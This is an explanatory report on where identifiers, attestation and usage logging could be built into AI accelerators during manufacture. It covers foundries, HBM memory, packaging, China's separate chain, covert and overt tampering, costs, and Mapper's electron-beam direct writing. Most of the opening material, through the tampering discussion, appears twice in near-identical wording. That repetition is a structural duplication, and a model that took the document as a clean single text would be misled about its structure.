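# Where in the manufacture of AI accelerators to build in identifiers, attestation and usage logging

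## How an AI accelerator is made, by whom, and what could be built into it

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, sold in one package with its memory. Nvidia's data centre GPUs are the best-known examples. Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators, and only a handful of firms can make them, so they have drawn the attention of people who want to regulate AI or check that states keep an agreement about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large amounts of computing need buildings and electricity, which outsiders can detect; suppliers can withhold computing; and engineers can count it.

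Governments have so far controlled AI accelerators mostly through export licences and paperwork. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that neither exporters nor the US Department of Commerce can reliably find out who holds an accelerator after export. Eleven months earlier, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had proposed addressing part of the problem with protected mechanisms on the chip or next to it.

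Three such features recur in the proposals: an identifier that an owner cannot change without detection; an attestation, which is a signed statement by the device about what it is and what firmware or software it has loaded; and a usage log, which records how much work the accelerator has done. Each has to be built in at some manufacturing stage, called its insertion point. That stage largely determines which firms have to agree, how easily an owner can bypass the feature, and how much it adds to the cost.

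### From the design to the server rack

Production of an accelerator begins with a designer such as Nvidia, which owns no wafer factory. Engineers describe the circuit in code, design software turns the description into a layout of many layers, and a mask maker writes each layer onto a mask, the plate that carries the pattern for printing. Every copy of the chip is made with the same masks, so a circuit in the layout appears identically in each one without being fitted separately. Masks can therefore include a circuit that counts operations, but in ordinary production they cannot give each chip a different serial number.

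The masks go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects the first mask's pattern onto it, a step called lithography. It then etches away or adds material where the pattern allows, and repeats the cycle with the next mask. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light still print most layers on every advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. After some months the wafer carries dozens of copies of the processor, each called a die once it is cut out.

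Wafer test takes place before the wafer is cut into dies. Fine needles touch the contacts of each die, and a tester runs the circuit and rejects the dies that fail. The tester can also permanently burn microscopic fuses inside the die to switch off a faulty block or store a number. This step matters for governance because it is the first routine point at which two dies from the same masks can receive different contents. A manufacturer can use it to store a serial number or a device key, which is a secret number unique to one chip. Unless the chip generates its own key, the manufacturer has to trust the people who run the tester.

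Another firm makes the memory in a separate factory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies on top of a base die, which holds the stack's control circuits. Vertical wires through the silicon connect the layers. Making the base die has recently become a form of advanced processor manufacturing. 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that orders for HBM base dies helped raise the revenue of Samsung's foundry in the second quarter of 2026.

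A packaging plant then joins the processor to its memory. It sets the processor die and several HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer of wiring that connects them, and mounts the whole on a base that will connect to the circuit board. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, calls its version CoWoS, for "Chip on Wafer on Substrate". According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, by CSIS, another Washington think tank, all advanced AI chips use this basic design of HBM joined to a processor. CSIS also cites an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that memory accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

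Two of the insertion points under comparison, memory and packaging, are in the same physical location. A security function in the HBM base die and a separate security chip on the interposer would come from different firms, but both would be added to the accelerator in the same building. The consultancy Deloitte says regulators have more closely monitored the places where packagers join memory to processors since mid-2025, and it expects that packagers will have to disclose the location and destination of the product.

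Final test follows, at full speed and working temperature, and the maker can again write values into fuses. An assembler then mounts the package on a circuit board with voltage regulators, connectors and a management controller, which is a small separate computer that starts and monitors the board. Because a security chip would be a separate component, the assembler can add one with little trouble, but a determined owner can also unsolder it. In the last step, server integration, a builder combines boards with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling, and fills racks with them. Deloitte estimates that one AI server rack contains tens of thousands of parts.

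After delivery, an accelerator's hardware can be changed only by a retrofit, but its firmware, the low-level code that runs its components, can still be updated. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider firmware and software the fastest way to add a governance feature, but note that the feature then depends on the hardware's existing protections. They propose adding two physical parts. A separate, auditable guarantee processor would observe the accelerator and certify how its owner used it, and a secure enclosure would protect the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

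### The firms at each stage

Market researchers publish figures for most of these stages, but the figures measure different things. The foundry figures come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The memory shares are estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The packaging figure is a less certain estimate in AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which retells a report from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. The lithography capacity figure comes from Tom's Hardware.

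| Stage | Leading firms | Share or capacity in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Capacity for 65 machines in the year | Tom's Hardware |
| Wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of foundry revenue, second quarter | Focus Taiwan; Evertiq |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE, SPIL, Amkor and Intel behind it | TSMC: about 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of the year | AsiaAI.FYI |
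| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter (rounded) | EconoTimes |
| Boards and AI servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro, among others | No comparable figure | |

The foundry figure probably understates how far accelerators depend on TSMC, because it covers chips of every kind, including simple ones made on old production lines. 蘇 attributes TSMC's full order books for its advanced 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes to AI server chips. (The nanometre labels name process generations, and smaller numbers are newer.) Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, adds that Nvidia and Apple dominate the company's advanced wafer and packaging capacity.

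ASML's position is even stronger, at least on paper, because every foundry that wants EUV machines has to buy them from ASML, at prices that can reach $300 million each according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But ASML could not put an identifier into Nvidia's chips with the equipment it now sells, since the pattern comes from Nvidia's masks. A monopoly helps a governance scheme only if the monopolist can add the feature itself or make others add it. ASML could do only the second, and rather bluntly, by refusing a customer or shipping fewer machines.

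Packaging is concentrated today but may be less so in a few years. TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and it prioritizes accelerators on them, so server processors are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, as DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reports. TSMC is also expanding. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month next year, and AsiaAI.FYI reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. For now, a feature added during packaging would involve mainly one company, but several others are learning the same skill from the overflow work. If accelerators follow the server processors, each new plant will need its own supply of security parts and its own auditors.

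HBM still has three leading suppliers, but their ranking is changing. SK hynix had 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter and 50% in the second. 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook it in the third, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Those figures are rough because Bernstein inferred them from regional export statistics. 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint expects Samsung to be the largest supplier in 2027. The change in ranking makes little difference to anyone who wants a security function in the memory, because all three suppliers would still have to take part. A scheme with only one would miss about half the market or more, and accelerator designers who wanted to avoid the feature could buy from the other two.

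Boards and servers are the hardest stage to survey. The firms in the table are unranked examples, and there are many more. An accelerator designer can specify what goes on a board that carries its chip, which gives Nvidia some leverage that no assembler has.

### China's separate chain

A feature agreed among these firms would not reach every accelerator, because China has its own, less advanced production chain. Its centre is SMIC, which makes 7-nanometre AI chips for Huawei. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it uses multipatterning, which means exposing the wafer several times with DUV equipment to draw finer lines than one exposure allows. Deloitte describes such methods as effective, but much slower and more expensive.

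SMIC's 5.4% share of foundry revenue is a poor measure of China's accelerator output. 蘇 attributes the company's growth in the second quarter of 2026 to early orders for PCs and other consumer goods, the smaller chips that surround AI processors, and a memory shortage. The share does show that SMIC is a large company with room to grow, half a percentage point behind Samsung.

Memory has been the weaker part of China's supply chain. According to CSIS, Huawei used to get its HBM from the same three suppliers as everyone else, most notably Samsung, until the United States restricted sales of all but the oldest types to China in December 2024. According to Counterpoint, CXMT, the main Chinese maker of ordinary memory chips, had 9% of worldwide revenue from these chips in the third quarter of 2026, down from 10% in the second. That share doesn't show how much HBM CXMT can make.

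These facts affect the two main uses of hardware governance differently. For export control, the supply chain outside China matters, so the CNAS report of January 2024 reasonably said that a small number of allied countries would have to coordinate. A treaty that also bound China would need the same features in Huawei's accelerators, so a different set of companies and their government would have to consent. For this case, Petrie and Aarne suggest retrofitting, which means adding separately made parts to existing accelerators. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers can settle the question is getting shorter, and that the features a treaty needs most are the least developed.

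### Identifier, attestation and usage log

A smuggling case described in CNAS's working paper helps to distinguish the three features. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and later shipped them to China.

If each of the 2,400 accelerators had carried an identifier, the manufacturer would have recorded every number in a registry before sale, a step known as enrolment. An inspector in Malaysia could then have read the numbers, confirmed that these were the chips on the export papers, and come back three months later to check that they were still there. This requires only a well-kept list and a value that differs from chip to chip, stored where the owner cannot alter it. But the inspector has to read the numbers in person, because an owner who is asked for them by e-mail can send all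 2,400 correct numbers even after shipping the chips elsewhere.

Attestation lets an inspector confirm an accelerator's identity without travelling to it. The inspector's computer sends each accelerator a fresh random value, and the accelerator uses its device key to sign that value along with a measurement of the firmware it has loaded. Someone who has only copied the chip's identifying number cannot produce the signature. Attestation requires a secret that the chip's owner cannot extract and a root of trust, the small protected circuit whose key and code all later security checks rely on. Commercial products already have much of this. CNAS notes, for example, that Google uses such mechanisms to verify remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. The signature proves that a particular chip, in a particular state, has just responded. It does not prove where the chip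 was, though a quick reply can set an upper limit on the distance, and it does not show what work the chip did in the past.

The chips might instead be allowed to stay in Malaysia on condition that nobody uses them to train a very large model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, which can serve as the limit here. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a plausible round figure, all 2,400 together perform about 10<sup>18</sup> and would reach the limit in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or roughly four months. Ten genuine attestations in that time would not show whether the chips had been used to train such a model, so the inspector would also need a usage log.

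A log of this kind needs attestation, because trusting an unsigned total means trusting the owner. It also needs a circuit that sees the accelerator's work, storage that survives loss of power and can't be rolled back, and some protection against an owner who disconnects the meter. Petrie and Aarne's list of requirements includes access to workload data, accurate timekeeping, and confidential communication between devices. Devices need to communicate because one training run spreads over thousands of accelerators, and the total from one of them gives almost no information about the run. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and places on-chip counting among those that still require research and development, meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

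A manufacturing stage that suits an identifier may be useless for a usage log. Even a permanent mark on the package cannot record the computation inside, and a chip elsewhere on the board can monitor only the signals that pass along its own wires.

### Secret cheating and open defiance

The strength of protection needed depends on the opponent. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In the first, owners have little wish to cheat, and the security of today's commercial products may be enough. The other two are harder to design for.

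A covert adversary wants to break the rules while appearing to follow them. It might be a company that would lose its licence if caught, or a state that would rather comply with a treaty than be caught violating it. Tamper-evident hardware can work against such an owner because interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find. The owner may still succeed in opening the device, so this protection depends on someone inspecting it.

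Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every accelerator. If the owner has tampered with 120 of the 2,400 accelerators (5%), a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the owner has tampered with only 24 (1%), the chance falls below half. Sampling therefore catches cheating on a scale large enough to be useful to the owner but tends to miss smaller-scale cheating, which is an acceptable limitation for large training runs. This is also why Petrie and Aarne ask only for tamper evidence that would prevent tampering with a *large number* of devices from going undetected. These probabilities apply only if inspectors recognise the signs of tampering when they are present and the owner does not choose the sample.

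An overt adversary does not mind being detected. It might be a government that has renounced its treaty, or a buyer with smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors. A broken seal would not deter either. Against such adversaries, the hardware has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that when it detects interference, it erases its keys or disables the accelerator before the intruder gets any further. Petrie and Aarne connect the distinction with time, which I think makes it clearest.

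## How an AI accelerator is made, by whom, and what could be built into it

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, sold in one package with its memory. Nvidia's data centre GPUs are the best-known examples. Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators, and only a handful of firms can make them. Both facts have drawn interest from people who want to regulate AI or to check that states keep an agreement about it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: outsiders can detect large amounts of computing by the buildings and electricity it needs, suppliers can withhold it, and engineers can count it.

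Governments have so far relied mostly on export licences and paperwork to control AI accelerators. Neither the exporters nor the US Department of Commerce can reliably find out who holds an accelerator after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Eleven months earlier, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had proposed addressing part of the problem with protected mechanisms on the chip or next to it.

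Three such features recur in the proposals: an identifier that an owner cannot change without detection, an attestation (a signed statement by the device about its identity and the firmware or software it has loaded), and a usage log, which records how much work the accelerator has done. Each has to be added at some stage of manufacturing, called its insertion point. The insertion point largely determines which firms have to agree, how easily an owner can bypass the feature, and how much it adds to the cost.

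### From the design to the server rack

Production of an AI accelerator begins with a designer such as Nvidia, which owns no wafer factory. Engineers describe the circuit in code, design software turns the description into a layout of many layers, and a mask maker writes each layer onto a mask, the plate that carries the pattern for printing. The same masks are used for every copy of the chip, so any circuit in the layout appears identically in each accelerator without being installed separately. Masks can therefore supply a circuit that counts operations but not, in ordinary production, a different serial number for each chip.

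The masks go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. In a step called lithography, the foundry coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects the first pattern onto it. It then etches away or adds material where the pattern allows, and repeats the cycle with the next mask. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light still print most of the layers on every advanced chip (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*). After some months the wafer carries dozens of copies of the processor, each of which is called a die once it is cut out.

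Wafer test takes place before the wafer is cut into dies. Fine needles touch the contacts of each die, and a tester runs the circuit and rejects the dies that fail. The tester can also permanently burn microscopic fuses inside the die to switch off a faulty block or store a number. This step matters for governance because it is the first routine point at which two dies from the same masks can receive different contents. A manufacturer can use it to store a serial number or a device key, which is a secret number unique to one chip. Unless the chip generates its own key, the manufacturer has to trust the people who run the tester to keep the key secret.

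Another firm makes the memory in a separate factory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies on top of a base die, which holds the stack's control circuits. Vertical wires through the silicon connect the layers. Making the base die has recently become advanced chipmaking in itself. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports that orders for HBM base dies helped raise the revenue of Samsung's foundry in the second quarter of 2026.

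The packaging plant then sets the processor die and several HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a layer whose wiring connects the processor to its memory, and mounts the whole on a base that will connect to the circuit board. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, calls its version of this process CoWoS, for "Chip on Wafer on Substrate". *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes HBM joined to a processor in this way as the basic design of all advanced AI chips. It also cites an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that memory accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

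Memory and packaging, two of the insertion points under comparison, share a physical location. A security function in the HBM base die and a separate security chip on the interposer would come from different firms, but both would be added to the accelerator in the same building. The consultancy Deloitte says that by mid-2025 regulators were more closely monitoring the places where packagers join memory to processors, and it expects that packagers will have to disclose the product's location and destination.

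Final test follows, at full speed and working temperature, and gives the maker another chance to write values into fuses. An assembler then mounts the package on a circuit board, together with voltage regulators, connectors and a management controller, a small separate computer that starts and monitors the board. The assembler can also add a security chip. Because the chip is a separate component, it is easy to add, but a determined owner can also unsolder it. In the last step, server integration, a builder combines boards with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling, and fills racks with them. Deloitte estimates that one AI server rack contains tens of thousands of parts.

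After delivery, an accelerator's hardware can be changed only by a retrofit, but its firmware, the low-level code that runs the device's components, can still be updated. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, regard firmware and software as the fastest way to add a governance feature, with the drawback that the feature then depends on whatever protection the hardware already has. They propose a separate, auditable guarantee processor, which would observe the accelerator and certify how its owner used it, and a secure enclosure, which would guard against physical tampering.

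### The firms at each stage

Market researchers publish figures for most of these stages, but the figures measure different things. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) both take their foundry figures from the research firm TrendForce. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimates of the memory shares. The packaging figure is a less reliable estimate from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which retells a report from the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. Tom's Hardware gives the lithography capacity.

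| Stage | Leading firms | Share or capacity in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Capacity for 65 machines in the year | Tom's Hardware |
| Wafers, all generations | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of foundry revenue, second quarter | Focus Taiwan; Evertiq |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE, SPIL, Amkor and Intel behind it | TSMC: about 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of the year | AsiaAI.FYI |
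| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter (rounded) | EconoTimes |
| Boards and AI servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro, among others | No comparable figure | |

The foundry figure probably understates how far accelerators depend on TSMC, because it covers chips of every kind, including simple ones from old production lines. 蘇 reports that AI server chips keep TSMC's advanced 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines full (the labels name process generations, and smaller numbers are newer). Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, adds that Nvidia and Apple dominate the company's advanced wafer and packaging capacity.

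ASML's position is stronger still, at least in theory. Every foundry that wants EUV machines has to buy them from ASML, at prices that can reach $300 million each, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But ASML could not put an identifier into Nvidia's chips with the equipment it now sells, because the pattern comes from Nvidia's masks. Its only option would be the crude one of refusing to supply foundries that print chips without an identifier.

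Accelerator packaging is concentrated at TSMC today, so a feature added at this step would involve mainly one company, but that may change in a few years. TSMC is expanding its CoWoS lines. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) relays market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month that year, and AsiaAI.FYI reports a plan for 260,000 by 2028. But the lines are full and accelerators get priority on them, so server processors are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). These companies are learning the same skill from the overflow work. If accelerators follow the server processors, each new plant will need its own supply of security parts and its own auditors.

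HBM still has three leading suppliers, but their ranking is changing. SK hynix had 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter and 50% in the second. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein inferred those figures from regional export statistics, so they are rough. The research firm Counterpoint expects Samsung to be the largest supplier in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). A security function in the memory would still need all three suppliers to take part, because a scheme with only one would miss about half the market or more, and a designer who wanted to avoid the feature could buy from the other two.

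Boards and servers are the hardest stage to survey. The firms in the table are examples, in no particular order, and there are many more. An accelerator designer can specify what goes on a board that carries its chip, which gives Nvidia leverage at this stage that no single assembler has.

### China's separate chain

Even if all these firms agreed on a feature, it would not reach every accelerator, because China has its own, less advanced supply chain. That chain centres on SMIC, which makes 7-nanometre AI chips for Huawei. SMIC has no access to EUV machines, so it exposes the wafer several times with DUV equipment to draw finer lines than one exposure allows. Deloitte describes such methods as effective, but much slower and more expensive.

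SMIC's 5.4% share of foundry revenue is a poor measure of China's accelerator output. 蘇 attributes SMIC's second-quarter growth to early orders for PCs and other consumer goods, to the smaller chips that surround AI processors, and to a memory shortage. The figure does show that SMIC is large, half a percentage point behind Samsung, and has room to grow.

Memory has been the weaker part of Huawei's supply chain. According to CSIS, Huawei used to get its HBM from the same three suppliers as everyone else, most notably Samsung. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales to China of all but the older types of HBM, and even those may not be used in AI chips. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had 9% of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 10% in the second, according to Counterpoint. HBM is a type of DRAM, but these figures don't show how much HBM CXMT can make.

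Hardware governance for export control depends on the supply chain outside China, so the CNAS report of January 2024 could reasonably say that only a small number of countries would have to coordinate. A treaty that also bound China would need the same features in Huawei's accelerators, and therefore the consent of a different set of companies and their government. Petrie and Aarne see a role here for retrofitting existing accelerators with separately made parts, because this depends less on the chip's designer. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers can settle the question is getting shorter, and that the features a treaty needs most are the least developed.

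### Identifier, attestation and usage log

A smuggling case in CNAS's working paper helps distinguish identifiers, attestation and usage logging. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

Suppose first that each of the 2,400 accelerators had carried an identifier. Before sale, the manufacturer would have entered every number in a registry so that others could recognise the chip later (this is called enrolment). An inspector in Malaysia could then have read the numbers, checked them against the export papers, and returned three months later to see whether the chips were still there. This requires only a value that differs from chip to chip, stored where the owner cannot alter it, and a well-kept list. But the inspector has to go in person, because an owner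 who is asked for the numbers by e-mail can send all 2,400 correctly even if the chips are no longer there.

Attestation lets an inspector check accelerators remotely. Each accelerator signs a fresh statement with its device key, which someone who has only copied its identifying number cannot do. For this the chip needs a secret that its owner cannot extract, and a root of trust, the small protected circuit whose key and code all later security checks rely on. Commercial products already have much of this; Google, for example, remotely checks the integrity of chips in its data centres, as CNAS notes. The signature proves that a particular chip, in a particular state, responded just now. It does not by itself prove where the chip was, and it cannot show what work the chip did last month.

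Suppose instead that the chips may legally stay in Malaysia, provided nobody uses them to train a very large model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which can serve as the limit here. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible round figure, all 2,400 together perform about 10¹⁸ and would reach the limit in about 10⁷ seconds, or roughly four months. The inspector could not tell from ten genuine attestations in that time whether the owner had crossed the limit, and would need a usage log to find out.

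A log of this kind must rely on attestation, because without a signature there is only the owner's word for the total. It also needs a circuit that can observe the accelerator's work, memory that keeps its contents without power and that nobody can reset to an earlier value, and some protection against an owner who disconnects the meter. Petrie and Aarne's requirements include access to workload data, accurate timekeeping, and secure communication between devices. The devices need to communicate because one training run is spread over thousands of accelerators, and the total for a single chip reveals almost nothing about the run. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and places on-chip counting among those that still need research and development, because it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

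A manufacturing stage that suits an identifier may be useless for adding a usage log. Even a permanent mark on the package has no connection to the computation inside, and a chip elsewhere on the board can measure only what passes along its own wires.

### Secret cheating and open defiance

How strong the protection must be depends on the opponent. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. In the first, owners have little wish to cheat, and the security of today's commercial products may be enough. The main design problem is protecting against owners who cheat secretly or openly defy the rules.

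A covert adversary wants to break the rules while appearing to follow them. It might be a company that would lose its licence if caught, or a state that values its place in a treaty. Against such an owner, it can be enough to make the hardware tamper-evident, so that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. The owner may still manage to open the device, so this protection depends on someone inspecting it.

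Inspectors can check a random sample of accelerators instead of all of them. If the owner has tampered with 5% of the 2,400 accelerators, or 120, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the owner has tampered with 1%, or 24, the chance falls below half. Sampling therefore catches large-scale tampering but tends to miss smaller cases, which is acceptable if the concern is large training runs. Petrie and Aarne accordingly require only that tamper evidence make it impossible to tamper with a *large number* of devices undetected. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise signs of tampering when they are present and that the owner does not choose the sample.

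A broken seal does not deter an overt adversary, such as a government that has renounced its treaty or a buyer with smuggled chips in a country that admits no inspectors. Against such an adversary, the hardware has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that when it detects interference, it erases its keys or disables the accelerator before the intruder gets any further. According to Petrie and Aarne, evidence of tampering is enough to back a claim about what an owner has done with the accelerators, but backing a promise about what the owner will do requires hardware that stops working for anyone who tries to escape the promise.

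Tamper response is also risky, because a false alarm can destroy a working accelerator worth tens of thousands of dollars. Ansari thinks tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware, since the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear sites without relying on unbreakable equipment. This is persuasive while inspectors have access. But tamper evidence is useless once a state expels them, so a treaty meant to prevent a sudden dash for a more powerful system would need more.

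CNAS proposes starting with firmware, which could serve as an early form of operating licence for exports at high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident devices would follow where occasional inspections are possible, and later hardware would be strong enough to make inspections less necessary. Its report estimated that the technical work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. The owner of an accelerator has physical access to it, and today's commercial mechanisms, according to CNAS's working paper, are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with such access.

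### Four criteria and a yardstick for cost

The manufacturing stages where a feature could be added can be compared by how much a few firms dominate each stage, how many firms must cooperate, how hard the feature is to bypass, and how much it costs.

The table above gives a fair idea of how concentrated each stage is, but the number of firms that must cooperate also depends on the feature. TSMC would make a counting circuit on the processor die along with the rest of the chip, and would hardly need to know its purpose. The designers would have to agree to it, which means Nvidia and AMD, and also Amazon and Google, which design their own accelerators. A function in the HBM base die would need the cooperation of the three memory makers and of every designer whose processor had to work with it. An identifier also needs someone to run the registry, whatever stage it is added at.

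One way to bypass a security part is to obtain accelerators before it is fitted. Petrie and Aarne observe that this is harder if the guarantee processor sits on the main chip, because the same mask prints both and there is no unguarded version to steal. Signals that never leave the die are also harder to falsify, whereas a retrofitted part is easier to separate from the accelerator it monitors. However, circuits spread deep inside a proprietary chip are difficult for outsiders to audit, and a feature that only its manufacturer can check is of limited use between rival states. To address this, Petrie and Aarne suggest a self-contained block on the die, with a published design.

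Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of 1 to 2% would be tolerable in typical scenarios, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if the project had high-level backing. Their design goals refer to the total cost of a data centre. Deloitte expects spending on AI data centres of roughly $500 billion in 2026, so on that basis the three levels come to $5–10 billion, $25 billion and $100 billion a year. Deloitte also attributes 50 to 60% of the spending to chips, so 1 to 2% of a data centre's cost is roughly 2 to 4% of its chip bill.

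An added part usually has drawbacks beyond its price. A security chip that fails after packaging can make a good processor die and several stacks of memory unusable. Petrie and Aarne also list power consumption, cooling, slower connections between accelerators and lower reliability as burdens to avoid.

Changes made at the early stages also involve the longest delays. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a change to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that the older generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, accelerators with the new hardware would replace the older ones in frontier development sometime between 2030 and 2034.

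## Writing a different identifier into each chip during lithography: Mapper and Multibeam

A chip could receive its own number as early as the printing of the wafer, before anyone has tested the chip, cut it out or sold it. Ordinary lithography cannot give each chip a different number, because it prints every copy from the same masks. The printing machine, called a scanner, shrinks the mask's image to a quarter of its size and exposes one field of 26 by 33 millimetres at a time. It repeats the same image across the wafer, which holds about 91 fields according to Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light*.

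A mask can hold several small chips with different numbers, but the same numbers repeat in every field it prints. A large accelerator die takes up most of a field, so only one fits on a mask. Making a separate mask for each chip would cost far more than the chip is worth.

The alternative is to draw the pattern with a beam of electrons. A computer steers the beam and switches it on and off according to a data file, so the operator can give each die a different pattern by changing the file. According to Multibeam's *Security Lithography*, IBM developed this method, called direct writing, in the 1980s. It is slow because a single beam draws one feature after another, while a scanner exposes a large area at once. Clarke writes in *E-beam litho enables secure chip partnership* that chipmakers have therefore hardly used it in production, and that interest has come mainly from users with more time,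 such as mask makers.

### Mapper's 65,000 beams

Mapper, a Dutch company spun off from Delft University of Technology in 2000, tried to speed up direct writing by using thousands of beams at once. It first hoped to compete with optical lithography in ordinary production. When EUV machines began to succeed, it started marketing its machine as a way to make unique chips, according to van Gerven in *Pentagon pushed for ASML’s acquisition of Mapper*.

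Mapper installed that machine, the FLX-1200, at the French research institute CEA-Leti in Grenoble. It had about 65,000 beams in groups of 49. The beams swept sideways together over two micrometres while the wafer moved underneath, and the machine could switch each one on or off separately, roughly as an inkjet printer does with its nozzles. *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (Wieland, Pradelles and colleagues, 2019) gives its speed as one 300-millimetre wafer an hour, with patterns as fine as those of the 28-nanometre generation. eeNews Europe's *Dutch collaboration aims to bring secure ICs and support to market* puts the speed at a few wafers an hour. Thomas Uhrmann of the equipment maker EV Group has called 60 an hour standard in chip production, so a factory working at that pace would have needed dozens of Mapper's machines.

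The plan was for scanners to print everything the chips had in common. The wafer would make one additional trip to the electron-beam machine for the part that differed, a layer of vias, which are the small vertical connections between one level of wiring and the next. Each via position can store a bit, because the two wires there are connected only if the via is present. A circuit on the chip can read a row of these positions as a number.

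Essomba, ten Berge and colleagues (2018), in *Process development of a maskless N40 via level for security application*, tried this for a 40-nanometre process, which was already old at the time. They first wrote and etched the vias with a different electron-beam machine, on test layers and then on product wafers. With the FLX-1200, they wrote and etched vias on the test layers, but on a product wafer they had only exposed the pattern and not yet etched it. They had therefore not made a finished chip with a readable number, and they described the process as ready for first demonstrations to customers. CEA-Leti was more confident in its announcement. It described a machine that could mark each chip individually with good production throughput, and said that several manufacturers wanted to test the method on their wafers.

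Mapper's partners wanted to go beyond serial numbers. Clarke describes a partnership called TrulyUniqueChips that wanted to vary gates and wiring from chip to chip and build a cryptographic key into each. An attacker who had broken one chip would have to start again with the next, which would make the attack uneconomic.

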